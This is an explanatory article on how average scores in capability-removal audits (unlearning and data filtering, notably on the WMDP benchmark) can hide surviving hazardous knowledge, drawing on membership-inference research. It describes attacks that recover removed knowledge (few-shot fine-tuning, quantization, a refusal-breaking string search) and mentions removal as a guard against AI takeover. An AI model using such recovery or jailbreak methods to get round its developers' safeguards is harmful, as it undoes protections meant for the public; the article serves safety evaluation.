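# Why average scores hide the worst cases in capability removal audits

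## What does a capability removal audit measure?

A capability removal audit tests whether an AI model, usually a large language model, still has knowledge or skills that its developer tried to keep out of it. Large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and what they learn is stored in billions of numbers called weights. This first stage of training, called pretraining, does not separate harmless knowledge from dangerous knowledge. The text that lets a model help a biology student also contains facts that could help somebody build a weapon. Capability removal is any training method meant to leave a model without a given body of knowledge or skill. Auditors usually report the result as an aggregate score, a single number computed over many test questions, which can look safe even when the model still gives a few dangerous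 answers.

Developers more commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal leaves the knowledge in place, and people can get at it with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the refusal) or fine-tuning (brief further training on chosen examples). Neither method can extract knowledge that the model lacks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for models that stay behind a company's interface, where the developer can remove the knowledge before anyone uses the model. The stakes are higher with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't recall the copies. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an online essay, suggests also using removal to guard against the AI itself, by stripping early powerful systems of virology and most facts about the laboratory that runs them, so that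 a system with bad aims would find a takeover harder.

### Unlearning and filtering

Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, the examples to remove, and a retain set, the examples whose influence should stay. Training then minimises a sum of two terms,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}},$$

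where α sets how much preserving the rest of the model counts. The crudest forget term rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly. Li and colleagues used a subtler one. They compared the model's internal activity after a prompt calling it a novice in, say, bioterrorism with its activity after a prompt calling it an expert. They then pushed its activity on hazardous text in the novice direction while holding its activity on ordinary text near the original. All this costs far less than training a new model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) names a basic limit, though: a model may reconstruct a missing capability from what remains. The word "unlearning" also stretches to methods that involve no training. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, includes some that corrupt the input or edit the model's activity as it runs. Those leave the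 weights as they were, so they are not capability removal in the strict sense.

Filtering works on the data before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a keyword list that flags documents with two or more suspect terms, and a classifier that can pick out the harmless ones to keep. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-weight models kept their general abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth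 of the compute. They also report that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering. Developers of biological models rely on it heavily. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans.

Data filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flags is harmless and it misses about 2% of the hazardous documents. Those missed documents may not be spread evenly over the topic and could all concern the same few facts. Shilov and colleagues tried a method that tolerates such errors. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted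 subject, kept text recognised as being on that subject from updating the rest, and set the reserved part to zero after training. In a trial with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, even unlabelled Spanish text updated mainly the reserved part.

### Three claims an auditor may make

A developer who has done any of this will want to say that the capability is gone. That claim can mean three things, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

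The claim may be that certain training examples no longer influence the model. This was the original aim of unlearning, which grew out of privacy law and people's right to have their personal data erased. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), the accepted standard is a new model trained from scratch on everything except the data to be removed. This retrained model is the clearest case of a reference model, a comparable model that never learned the item and so shows how a model behaves without it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning by how close it comes to this standard. Exact unlearning yields a model equivalent to the retrained one, approximate unlearning yields a statistically similar one, and heuristic unlearning aims only at a model that will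 not produce the forbidden content. Even exact unlearning does not guarantee that the model will lack the knowledge that was meant to be removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include personal photographs in which the character appears.

The claim may also be that the knowledge is no longer in the weights, whatever the prompt. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines this precisely. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that instead. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights would have been the same in either case, apart from the randomness of training.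 Formally, the mutual information between U(θ) and Y must be zero, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the answer.

Nobody can compute that quantity directly, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They take independent facts, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on some, and test it on the others. If the held-out answers come back, they were still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy under every unlearning method they tried. Feng and colleagues object that fine-tuning in tests of this kind can teach the model new answers as well as reveal ones it retained. When they fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, it improved on questions about other invented authors it had never been trained on. The objection has less force against Deeb and Roger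 because they chose facts, such as the years of historical events, where learning one helps little with the others. Still, recovered accuracy needs to be compared with that of a reference model put through the same fine-tuning.

The weakest claim, about behaviour, is that the model no longer shows the knowledge when asked. This is also the easiest claim to test, and the only one most audits test. Neither of the other claims implies it, because a prompt can supply knowledge that the weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biothreat questions once the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

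### The usual procedure

An auditor first chooses items, which are the individual units an audit can test, such as facts, procedures, questions or training examples. In the audit that Li and colleagues made standard, the items are four-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The model's answer to each question is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. A correct answer scores one and a wrong answer scores zero, and the mean of these scores is the model's accuracy. The auditor compares this accuracy with chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on four-choice questions. Finally, the auditor checks for collateral damage on separate benchmarks. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation.

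Li and colleagues' results show how people read such an audit. Unlearning reduced the biosecurity accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity accuracy from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 7.20. A rival method left biosecurity accuracy at 59.5% and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation, reducing its MT-Bench score to 1.00. Li and colleagues' method looks clearly successful on these numbers, but the MMLU average hides steep drops in accuracy on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forbidden ones, because the other subjects diluted the loss.

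The procedure supports only the claim about behaviour, and only for one way of asking the questions. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the right answers from the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. However, Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning restored most of the lost score. A model unlearned with RMU, another method credited to Li's group, scored 29.9% on the biosecurity questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

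### True and false positives

An item is intact if the developer meant to remove it but the model can still produce or use it. A positive result means that the item is intact, just as a positive medical test means that the disease is present. A test can therefore classify a removed item as intact, which is a false positive, or an intact item as removed, which is a false negative.

| | Item is intact | Item is gone |
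|---|---|---|
| Test flags the item | True positive | False positive |
| Test does not flag the item | False negative | True negative |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of intact items that the test flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of absent items that it wrongly flags. Suppose an auditor flags an item whenever the model answers its four-choice question correctly. A model that has lost the item and guesses is right one time in four, so the FPR is 25%. Mean accuracy is then the share of items in the top row of the table, which includes both true and false positives. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know how often the test flags items that are certainly absent, and a reference model supplies such items.

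Much of the thinking about these two rates comes from privacy research, particularly on membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, a successful inference would reveal that somebody was a patient there. Researchers in that field found that an attack's average score can look harmless while the attack exposes a few people with near certainty, so they changed what they report. The argument about removal audits relies on that lesson but does not use the test itself, at least not directly. Deeb and Roger note that membership inference concerns whether a data point was in the training corpus, whereas someone worried about misuse wants to know whether the model has the knowledge, whatever its source.

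### Four things a score may average over

A figure like 29.3% is an average over questions. It also depends on which output the model happened to give, how the auditor worded the questions and which training run produced the model. Auditors can average over each of these too, but they often use only one output, wording or training run and treat it as representative.

An average over a thousand questions gives each one a weight of one thousandth, however dangerous its answer. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and averaging it carries a related risk. A few badly mispredicted tokens can raise the mean while the model predicts the others as well as before. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by looking at the loss on each token, and found that it had risen broadly across biology tokens, so a few outliers did not account for the mean.

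Sampled outputs matter because a language model has no single answer to a question. It assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software around it picks one. Under greedy decoding the software always picks the most probable token, while many deployed systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, observe that unlearning benchmarks rely almost entirely on greedy decoding. An answer with a probability of 1% will normally not appear there at all, and it barely moves an average over samples, but a user who asks 64 times has about a 47% chance of seeing it. Their own measure takes the most revealing of k responses:

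$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big],$$

where each S, between 0 and 1, scores how well one response matches the supposedly forgotten answer. One of their examples concerns the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666. Three unlearned models produced irrelevant text under greedy decoding, and all three gave the right number, 669, in the worst of 64 samples. So did the model retrained without the forget set. One hit in many tries is therefore weak evidence that an item is intact, unless the reference model hits less often.

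The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 paraphrases of each question, asked each with and without unrelated questions and answers before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Compared with asking once, this raised measured accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% after unlearning. It also raised accuracy by 31% for the original model, before any unlearning, so a good part of the increase comes from giving a model more chances. The answer format can also change which method looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text. Circuit Breaking did slightly better when the model saw all four options together, but filtering did slightly better when the model judged each answer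 separately.

Training runs differ because chance enters through the starting weights and the order of the data, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Researchers commonly train one model and repeat only the unlearning step. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why that is not enough. With I training runs and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

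$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

so more unlearning runs shrink only the second term. In their image-classification experiments one deterministic method had a variance in forget-set accuracy equivalent to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, all of it due to the training seed. Another method hardly varied at all, so the problem is not universal. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, found still larger swings on a face-recognition task, with standard deviations of up to 38 points over ten seeds. Their forget set held at most 18 images, however, and with so few, each image moves the score by more than five points.

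Repeating the training with different seeds is practical when the unwanted knowledge comes from fine-tuning, which took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes for a small language model. For a model pretrained on filtered data, each additional seed requires another pretraining run, and O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens.

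## How can a near-chance score leave dangerous items intact?

Suppose an unlearned model still knows the answers to k of the N four-choice questions in an audit and guesses on the rest. It gets all k right and, on average, a quarter of the others, so its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{k + 0.25\,(N-k)}{N} = 0.25 + 0.75\,\frac{k}{N}.$$

Each question the model can still answer adds only three-quarters of a mark to its expected score, because guessing would have earned the other quarter. Most audits of dangerous knowledge take their questions from Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions in the version now in general use. If the model can still answer 20 of them and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is 26.2%.

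An auditor would struggle to distinguish a model that still knows the answers to 20 of the 1,273 questions and guesses on the rest from one that guesses on all of them. Luck typically moves a pure guesser's score above or below 25% by the standard error, √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1273), or 1.2 percentage points. Twenty intact questions raise the expected score by slightly less than that. Under the usual one-sided 5% test, the auditor concludes that something survived only if a pure guesser would have less than a 5% chance of scoring as high. That threshold is about 27.0%, and the expected score reaches it only when about 34 questions are intact. Even then, the auditor has just an even chance of noticing, because luck is as likely to push the score below the threshold as above it.

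| Intact questions out of 1,273 | Expected accuracy | Chance of crossing the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 5% (a false alarm) |
| 20 | 26.2% | about 25% |
| 34 | 27.0% | about 50% |
| 51 | 28.0% | about 80% |

These figures make the audit look better than it is, because they assume that the model always answers an intact question correctly. An unlearned model may know the answer and still pick the wrong letter. If it answered its intact questions correctly only half the time, each would add a quarter of a mark to the expected score, and it would take about 102 of them to reach the threshold.

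They also assume that the model scores 25% on everything it has lost. If it scores some other share a on those questions, the expected accuracy becomes a + (1 − a)k/N. At a = 20%, a model with about 80 intact questions would score exactly 25%. A value of a below 25% is possible because many unlearning methods train the model to make the right answer less likely, and a model that avoids right answers does worse than one that guesses. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recorded accuracies as low as 9.75% on cybersecurity questions where guessing would give 25%. The model with that score had also stopped producing fluent text, so some of its wrong answers may have come from a general failure to produce usable answers. Either way, it did not score 25% on lost questions. Without knowing a, an auditor can be sure only that the number of intact questions the model answered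 correctly is no larger than its total of correct answers, which is 318 for a score of 25% on WMDP-Bio.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Li and colleagues describe their unlearned Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score of 29.3% as near random. On the 1,520 questions in the early version of WMDP-Bio they used, that score is almost four standard errors above chance and is what one would expect with about 87 questions intact. A larger model, Yi-34B, scored 30.9%, which corresponds to about 120. Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score of 24.9% on 2,225 questions is consistent with pure guessing, but a model with 20 questions intact would also score that low about one time in five.

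Partial knowledge spread thinly over many questions would produce the same score, and so would questions that a clever guesser can answer, so the 87 and the 120 are not counts of surviving facts. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) tested the model Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice questions about invented authors it had never read about, and it got more than 60% right from the wording alone. In one question, about how a novelist used her Chilean background, only one of the six options mentioned Chile in a fitting way. They removed such questions before testing their own method. Testing a reference model would show how much of the excess over 25% comes from such guessing.

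### What the WMDP average measures

Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a language model might help someone carry out a biological, cyber or chemical attack, then wrote questions an attacker would need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

The WMDP questions leave out the most dangerous material because publishing it would help attackers. Li and colleagues distinguish general science, which a model should keep, from expert knowledge close to a hazard and from the hazardous knowledge itself. WMDP tests the expert knowledge. They reason that someone who doesn't know about a weapon's precursors and components will find it harder to build one, so removing that knowledge also removes much of the danger. They say that a low score means a model probably lacks the knowledge to help,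 while a high score doesn't prove that it could help, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. A removal audit depends on the inference from a low score to missing knowledge, which is sound for the subject as a whole but much weaker for any particular fact.

The average also weights subjects by how many questions the experts wrote on each. In the early version, the cybersecurity part had 410 questions on reading assembly code and only 21 on reconnaissance, which is gathering information about a target before an attack. A model that kept all 21 and lost everything else would score 0.7 points higher than one that lost everything, a difference of less than one standard error. An auditor who scored each category separately would see that the model answered every reconnaissance question correctly.

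Lang and colleagues complain that WMDP's cybersecurity section yields a single accuracy figure, and most researchers still don't break it down. Easley and Farquhar give one number per model, reporting that their method lowered accuracy on the section by 21.2 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) used the section as a sanity check on a new unlearning method and plotted the result against general ability.

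### The test on withheld questions

The best evidence that the average is a fair proxy comes from Li and colleagues. While writing the biosecurity questions, they withheld 122 from publication because they contained sensitive information. They later tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these questions, before and after unlearning. Both times, each model's accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones.

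This result is useful because nobody outside the project could have tuned a method to the withheld questions, which concern the knowledge that the public questions only approximate. If unlearning had removed the milder material and spared the worst, accuracy would have been higher on the withheld questions than on the public ones. For example, if a quarter of the withheld questions had stayed intact, accuracy on them would have been about 44%.

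The withheld score is still an average over a small set, though. With 122 questions, the standard error at chance level is 3.9 points, and it takes 10 or 11 intact questions to raise the expected score to the 5% threshold. So up to about a tenth of the most sensitive questions in the project could have survived with little effect on the comparison. The comparison, which covers only two models and one unlearning method, supports the claim that unlearning which lowers the public score will lower the score on more dangerous questions by a similar amount. It doesn't show which questions remain or whether the same ones would survive another method.

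One advantage of a small set of high-hazard questions is that each intact question moves the average more, by 0.6 points on a set of 122 compared with 0.06 points on a set of 1,273. An auditor who can get access to such a set could also list the answers the model got right.

Li and colleagues examined two individual items, one question from biosecurity and one from cybersecurity. They altered each question slightly so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, then ran an automated search for a string of text that would break the refusal. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but on the unlearned model it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. This is much stronger evidence about those two items than any benchmark score, but it doesn't extend to the thousands of questions they did not attack.

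### Harmless questions and missing topics

WMDP doesn't meet two assumptions behind the arithmetic so far: that every question is dangerous, and that the unlearning targets every dangerous topic.

Easley and Farquhar had people read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and found that 20 tested nothing dangerous. One asked which command changes the permissions of a file, and another asked which tool compresses files. A model that had lost every dangerous fact and kept its ordinary computing knowledge should still answer questions like these, so its score should be above 25%. They calculated how far above by assuming guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and Gemma 2 9B's original accuracy of 58% on the other 20:

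$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

They call this conservative because the harmless questions tend to be easy. If the model got all 20 of them right, the ideal score would be about 37%. The sample is small, so the true share of harmless questions could plausibly range from about 10% to 22%.

This makes chance level a poor target. A model that scores 25% on these questions has either lost harmless knowledge or is doing worse than guessing on some of them. A model that scores 37% may have kept all the harmless answers and no dangerous ones, or it may have kept only some of the harmless answers, plus dangerous ones amounting to nearly 9% of the whole test. In Easley and Farquhar's experiment, their own method left Gemma at about 37% and RMU left it at about 34%. Because the ideal score is somewhere between 30% and 37%, these results don't show which model kept more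 dangerous knowledge, though the usual reading would favor RMU for its lower score.

The other flaw is in the forget corpus, the documents that Li and colleagues supply for unlearning. Hu and colleagues point out that it does not cover every concept the questions test. This gap matters a great deal for their method, SHRED, which runs the model over each document and picks out the tokens the model found hardest to predict, usually names, dates and technical terms. It then trains the model to stop producing those tokens while leaving the rest of the sentence alone. If a concept never occurs in the corpus, SHRED has no tokens to pick for it.

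Other methods may work better, such as the one Li and colleagues designed to remove a whole subject using only a limited sample of it. How closely the documents match the questions also differs by field. The biosecurity corpus consists of papers that the experts used to write the questions, while the cybersecurity corpus consists of passages gathered by topic from GitHub, a code-hosting site. If a topic is missing from the corpus, the model is likely to still answer all the questions about it. That is worse than if it could answer the same number of questions scattered at random, because someone planning an attack needs related facts.

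### Which cyber knowledge survives

Few researchers have examined which parts of a real hazardous subject remain after unlearning. Lang and colleagues did so for cyberattacks, using a technique from education called cognitive diagnosis. Teachers use it to find out which parts of a syllabus a pupil has mastered when each exam question may draw on several parts.

They took their syllabus from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use, and divided it into 13 domains such as reconnaissance, initial access and "collection", the gathering of data from a system the attacker has entered. GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy questions and 8,000 hard ones, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. The "pupils" were two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in their original state and at several points during unlearning by eight methods. A diagnostic model then estimated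 each pupil's mastery of each domain from its pattern of right and wrong answers:

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \sigma\big(f\big((\theta_i - \beta_j)\odot Q_j\big)\big).$$

Here ŷ is the predicted probability that pupil i answers question j correctly, θ lists the pupil's mastery of each domain, β lists how hard the question is in each domain, and Q marks the domains the question involves. The function f never decreases as mastery grows, and σ converts its output to a probability. Fitting this equation to all the answers gives a profile of 13 mastery values for each pupil.

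Lang and colleagues unlearned one Llama model by combining gradient ascent, which rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly, with ordinary training on a retain set. Its accuracy fell from 61.96% to 16.81%, well below chance, yet its profile still showed proficiency in collection. Another Llama model, with an accuracy of 50.10%, had lost some knowledge overall but almost none about reconnaissance. Two more had similar accuracies, 56.27% and 57.39%, but most of the first model's loss was in how attackers acquire infrastructure and tools, while the second's was spread over several domains.

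In the same experiment, however, accuracy and average mastery had a correlation of 0.93 across the models, so the simple measure largely matches the elaborate one on how much knowledge remains in total. Diagnosis adds information about where that knowledge remains, but even this information is uncertain. Two Mistral models, for example, had almost identical accuracies, 27.24% and 27.06%. One diagnostic model gave them average mastery scores of 45.14 and 27.65, a second put them only about five points apart, and a third approach, which uses another language model to judge the answers, ranked them in the opposite order.

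The claim about collection also needs a comparison that Lang and colleagues did not make. All their student models derive from two models that had learned about cyberattacks, so the study has no baseline from a model that never learned the subject. A model that answers fewer than 17% of questions correctly has plainly changed, but it is unknown how much mastery of collection the equation would assign to a model that had never read about it. Moreover, a domain's score is itself an average, here over roughly 2,600 questions. Splitting one score into 13 will reveal a domain that survived whole, but a handful of intact procedures within a domain can be hidden by its score, just as they would be by the total.

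Lang and colleagues also built an automated agent that finds a surviving domain, generates new training text about it and unlearns it. The agent worked on the domains they chose, but it slightly reduced the models' other abilities. They decided which models needed this treatment by first looking for accuracies well above 25%. The Llama model with 16.81% did not qualify, so its knowledge of collection remained.

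### Evidence from harmless and invented facts

Other studies explain more about why some items survive, because the researchers controlled what the models learned. These studies used harmless or made-up facts, so the details of their results may not carry over to hazardous subjects.

One cause is repetition in the training data. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) generated 10,000 fictitious biographies and trained small GPT-2 models on them, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn questions about either the frequent group or a rare one. The two cases looked the same on the usual question-answering test, where the smallest model's accuracy on questions about people's employers dropped below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography instead, it did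 about 20 points better on the frequent group than on the rare one. The gap between question answering and sentence completion was wider in larger models. Another method, which trained the models to reply "I don't know", left sentence completion above 98% for both groups, so it had removed almost nothing.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared near each other in that text, and compared frequent pairs with pairs at least a hundred times rarer. Frequent facts were again harder to unlearn. In some cases the model stopped giving the answer when asked, but its score on true-or-false questions stayed at 99% or more.

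If hazardous knowledge behaves in the same way, the facts that survive unlearning will tend to be those that appear most often in the training text. That may be reassuring, since an attacker could find those facts elsewhere, and the specialised details that are hardest to find should be the easiest to remove. But a dangerous fact that many textbooks repeat could survive. Whether one surviving fact matters depends on what else an attacker has. Krishnan and colleagues did not test hazardous material.

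The kind of reasoning a question calls for makes a difference too. An unlearned model may fail to name a person's nationality and yet correctly name the continent that person's country is in. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built questions of this sort from general knowledge and from the Harry Potter books, using six logical patterns. A chain links two facts through a third thing that the question doesn't mention. An elimination question rules out the alternatives until one is left. A backward question denies a consequence of the fact and asks what follows. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and measured forgetting as the proportional fall in accuracy:

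$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

A value of 100% means that the model no longer answers any question of that type correctly, and a negative value means that it answers more of them than before. Some of the results differ enormously from one pattern to another:

| Method and model | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
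|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Vector, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| PALU, Qwen3-14B | 80.4% | 67.4% | 79.8% | −0.9% |
| Gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B | 29.3% | 24.1% | 7.4% | 84.0% |

Task Vector finds how training on the forget set would change the model's weights and subtracts that change from them, while PALU makes the model uncertain about the first few tokens of a forbidden answer. An auditor who tested PALU only with direct questions would report that it had removed four-fifths of the knowledge, but it seems to have removed none when tested with backward questions. No single type of question is the hardest for every method, so adding one type of indirect question to an audit would not be enough.

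These figures probably overstate how many facts survived. The answer to an indirect question is often easier to guess than the fact behind it. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, the fact to forget is that a man named Louis Joseph was French, and the indirect question is on which continent he held citizenship. A model with no memory of him could guess Europe from the name. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, and a language model graded the answers. As with Lang and colleagues' profiles, comparison with a reference model would show how much of the remaining accuracy is guesswork.

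Some of the direct answers that seemed forgotten were still in the model, however. Qian and colleagues asked for those answers again after quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. For Llama-3.1-8B unlearned by gradient ascent, 85.7% of them came back. Rounding adds no information, so the model must have kept those answers through unlearning. For the same model unlearned with PALU, only 4.0% came back.

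Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether forgetting carries over from one set of questions to another about the same claims. They extracted claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. For each claim, they generated up to eight questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. They split the questions into two sets, applied unlearning to one and tested the model on both. If unlearning removed the claim itself, accuracy should fall on both sets.

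A version of gradient ascent that also trains on a retain set lowered OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on computer science claims from 94.21% to 58.20% for the questions used in unlearning, but only from 89.17% to 88.24% for the others. A developer who unlearns on questions that resemble the audit's own could therefore lower the score and leave the model's knowledge of the claims almost intact. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by unlearning on documents and keeping the WMDP questions for the test.

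The exceptions to this pattern came mainly from Llama-3-8B under a method that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and also trains on a retain set. On medical claims, unlearning the first set of questions lowered accuracy on that set from 71.92% to 26.66% and on the second set from 56.49% to 15.43%. The model still did well on the retain questions, which came from the same papers and from papers they cite. But its score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, dropped from 64.75% to 47.29%, so general damage to the model may explain part of the apparent forgetting.

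## What did the membership inference debate show about average scores?

Average scores can hide a few exposed people in a privacy test, just as they can hide a few intact questions in a removal audit. Privacy researchers can study the problem more easily. Someone testing a membership inference attack usually trained the model, so they know which examples were in the training data and can check every guess, whereas nobody running a removal audit knows for certain which items are intact. In 2020 and 2021, several groups used such checks to show that the usual scores gave little information about an attack's most confident guesses.

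### Balanced accuracy and the ROC curve

The standard membership inference test is a guessing game. A researcher trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker an example from the training set (a member) or a fresh one from the same source (a non-member). The attacker can query the model and has to guess which it is. Most attacks compute a score for each example and guess "member" if the score is above some threshold. The simplest attack uses the model's loss. Training lowers the loss on members, so an example with a low loss is more likely to be a member.

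Researchers first judged attacks by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the examples are members. Here members are the positives and non-members the negatives, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})\big).$$

Random guessing scores 50%. Some papers instead report TPR − FPR, called "membership advantage", which gives the same information on a scale where random guessing scores zero.

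Balanced accuracy describes an attack at one threshold, while a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds. The researcher starts with a threshold so strict that the attack flags nothing, then gradually loosens it and plots the TPR against the FPR at each setting. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a better attack gives a curve above it. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces this to one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacking diffusion models, explains AUC as the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member.

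### Two attacks with the same score

Researchers criticized these measures on several grounds. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) argued that membership advantage misrepresents the leak in realistic settings, where members are not half of the candidates. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) objected that attacks built for high average accuracy fail to capture the risk to the most exposed records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made the fullest case in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They start from the point that a privacy attack only has to expose a few people with near certainty, even if it is useless against everyone else.

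Balanced accuracy ignores this because it averages over everyone. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a particular 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Attack A's accuracy is

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.5005,$$

which is exactly the same as attack B's. Yet attack A fully exposes one user in a thousand, while a verdict from attack B is hardly better than a coin toss for anybody.

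AUC doesn't separate the two attacks either. Carlini and colleagues report an AUC of about 51% for attack A, but that looks like a slip, since the arithmetic gives about 50.1%. The attacks differ only when the attacker has to keep false positives rare. With attack A, the attacker can keep the certain verdicts and drop nearly all the guesses. All of attack B's verdicts are equally reliable, so the attacker has to drop most of them at random and loses true positives as fast as false ones.

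| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| AUC | about 50.1% | about 50.05% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| TPR at 0.001% FPR | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Attack A finds twice as many members as attack B at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about a hundred times as many at 0.001%.

### An attack that fails where it is most confident

The loss attack had a similar problem in practice. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and held out another 25,000 as non-members. A simple loss threshold had a balanced accuracy of 60%, which suggests a worrying leak. They then looked at the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members. Only 48% of them were members, slightly worse than a coin toss. The 1% with the highest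 loss, which the attack ranks as least likely to be members, were all non-members.

The attack was good at recognising non-members but could not confidently identify members. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% it found no members, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. A clear, typical photograph of a ship gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so the pictures with the lowest loss are a mixture of members and non-members. A high loss is much more informative. The model had learned to classify its training pictures correctly, so a picture with a high loss was probably not one of them.

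### Reporting the low end of the curve

Carlini and colleagues propose fixing the FPR at a low value, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the TPR there. For an FPR of 0.1%, the tester sets the threshold so that only one known non-member in a thousand exceeds it, then counts the members that do. They also ask researchers to publish the whole ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On ordinary axes, all FPRs below 0.1% fall within the first thousandth of the plot's width, which is too narrow to read. A logarithmic scale makes the interval from 0.01% to 0.1% as wide as the one from 10% to 100%.

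AUC is a poor guide to confident guesses because the part of the curve below an FPR of 0.1% spans only a thousandth of the width, so it can add at most 0.001 to the area. More than half of the area comes from the part above an FPR of 50%, where an attacker would wrongly flag most non-members.

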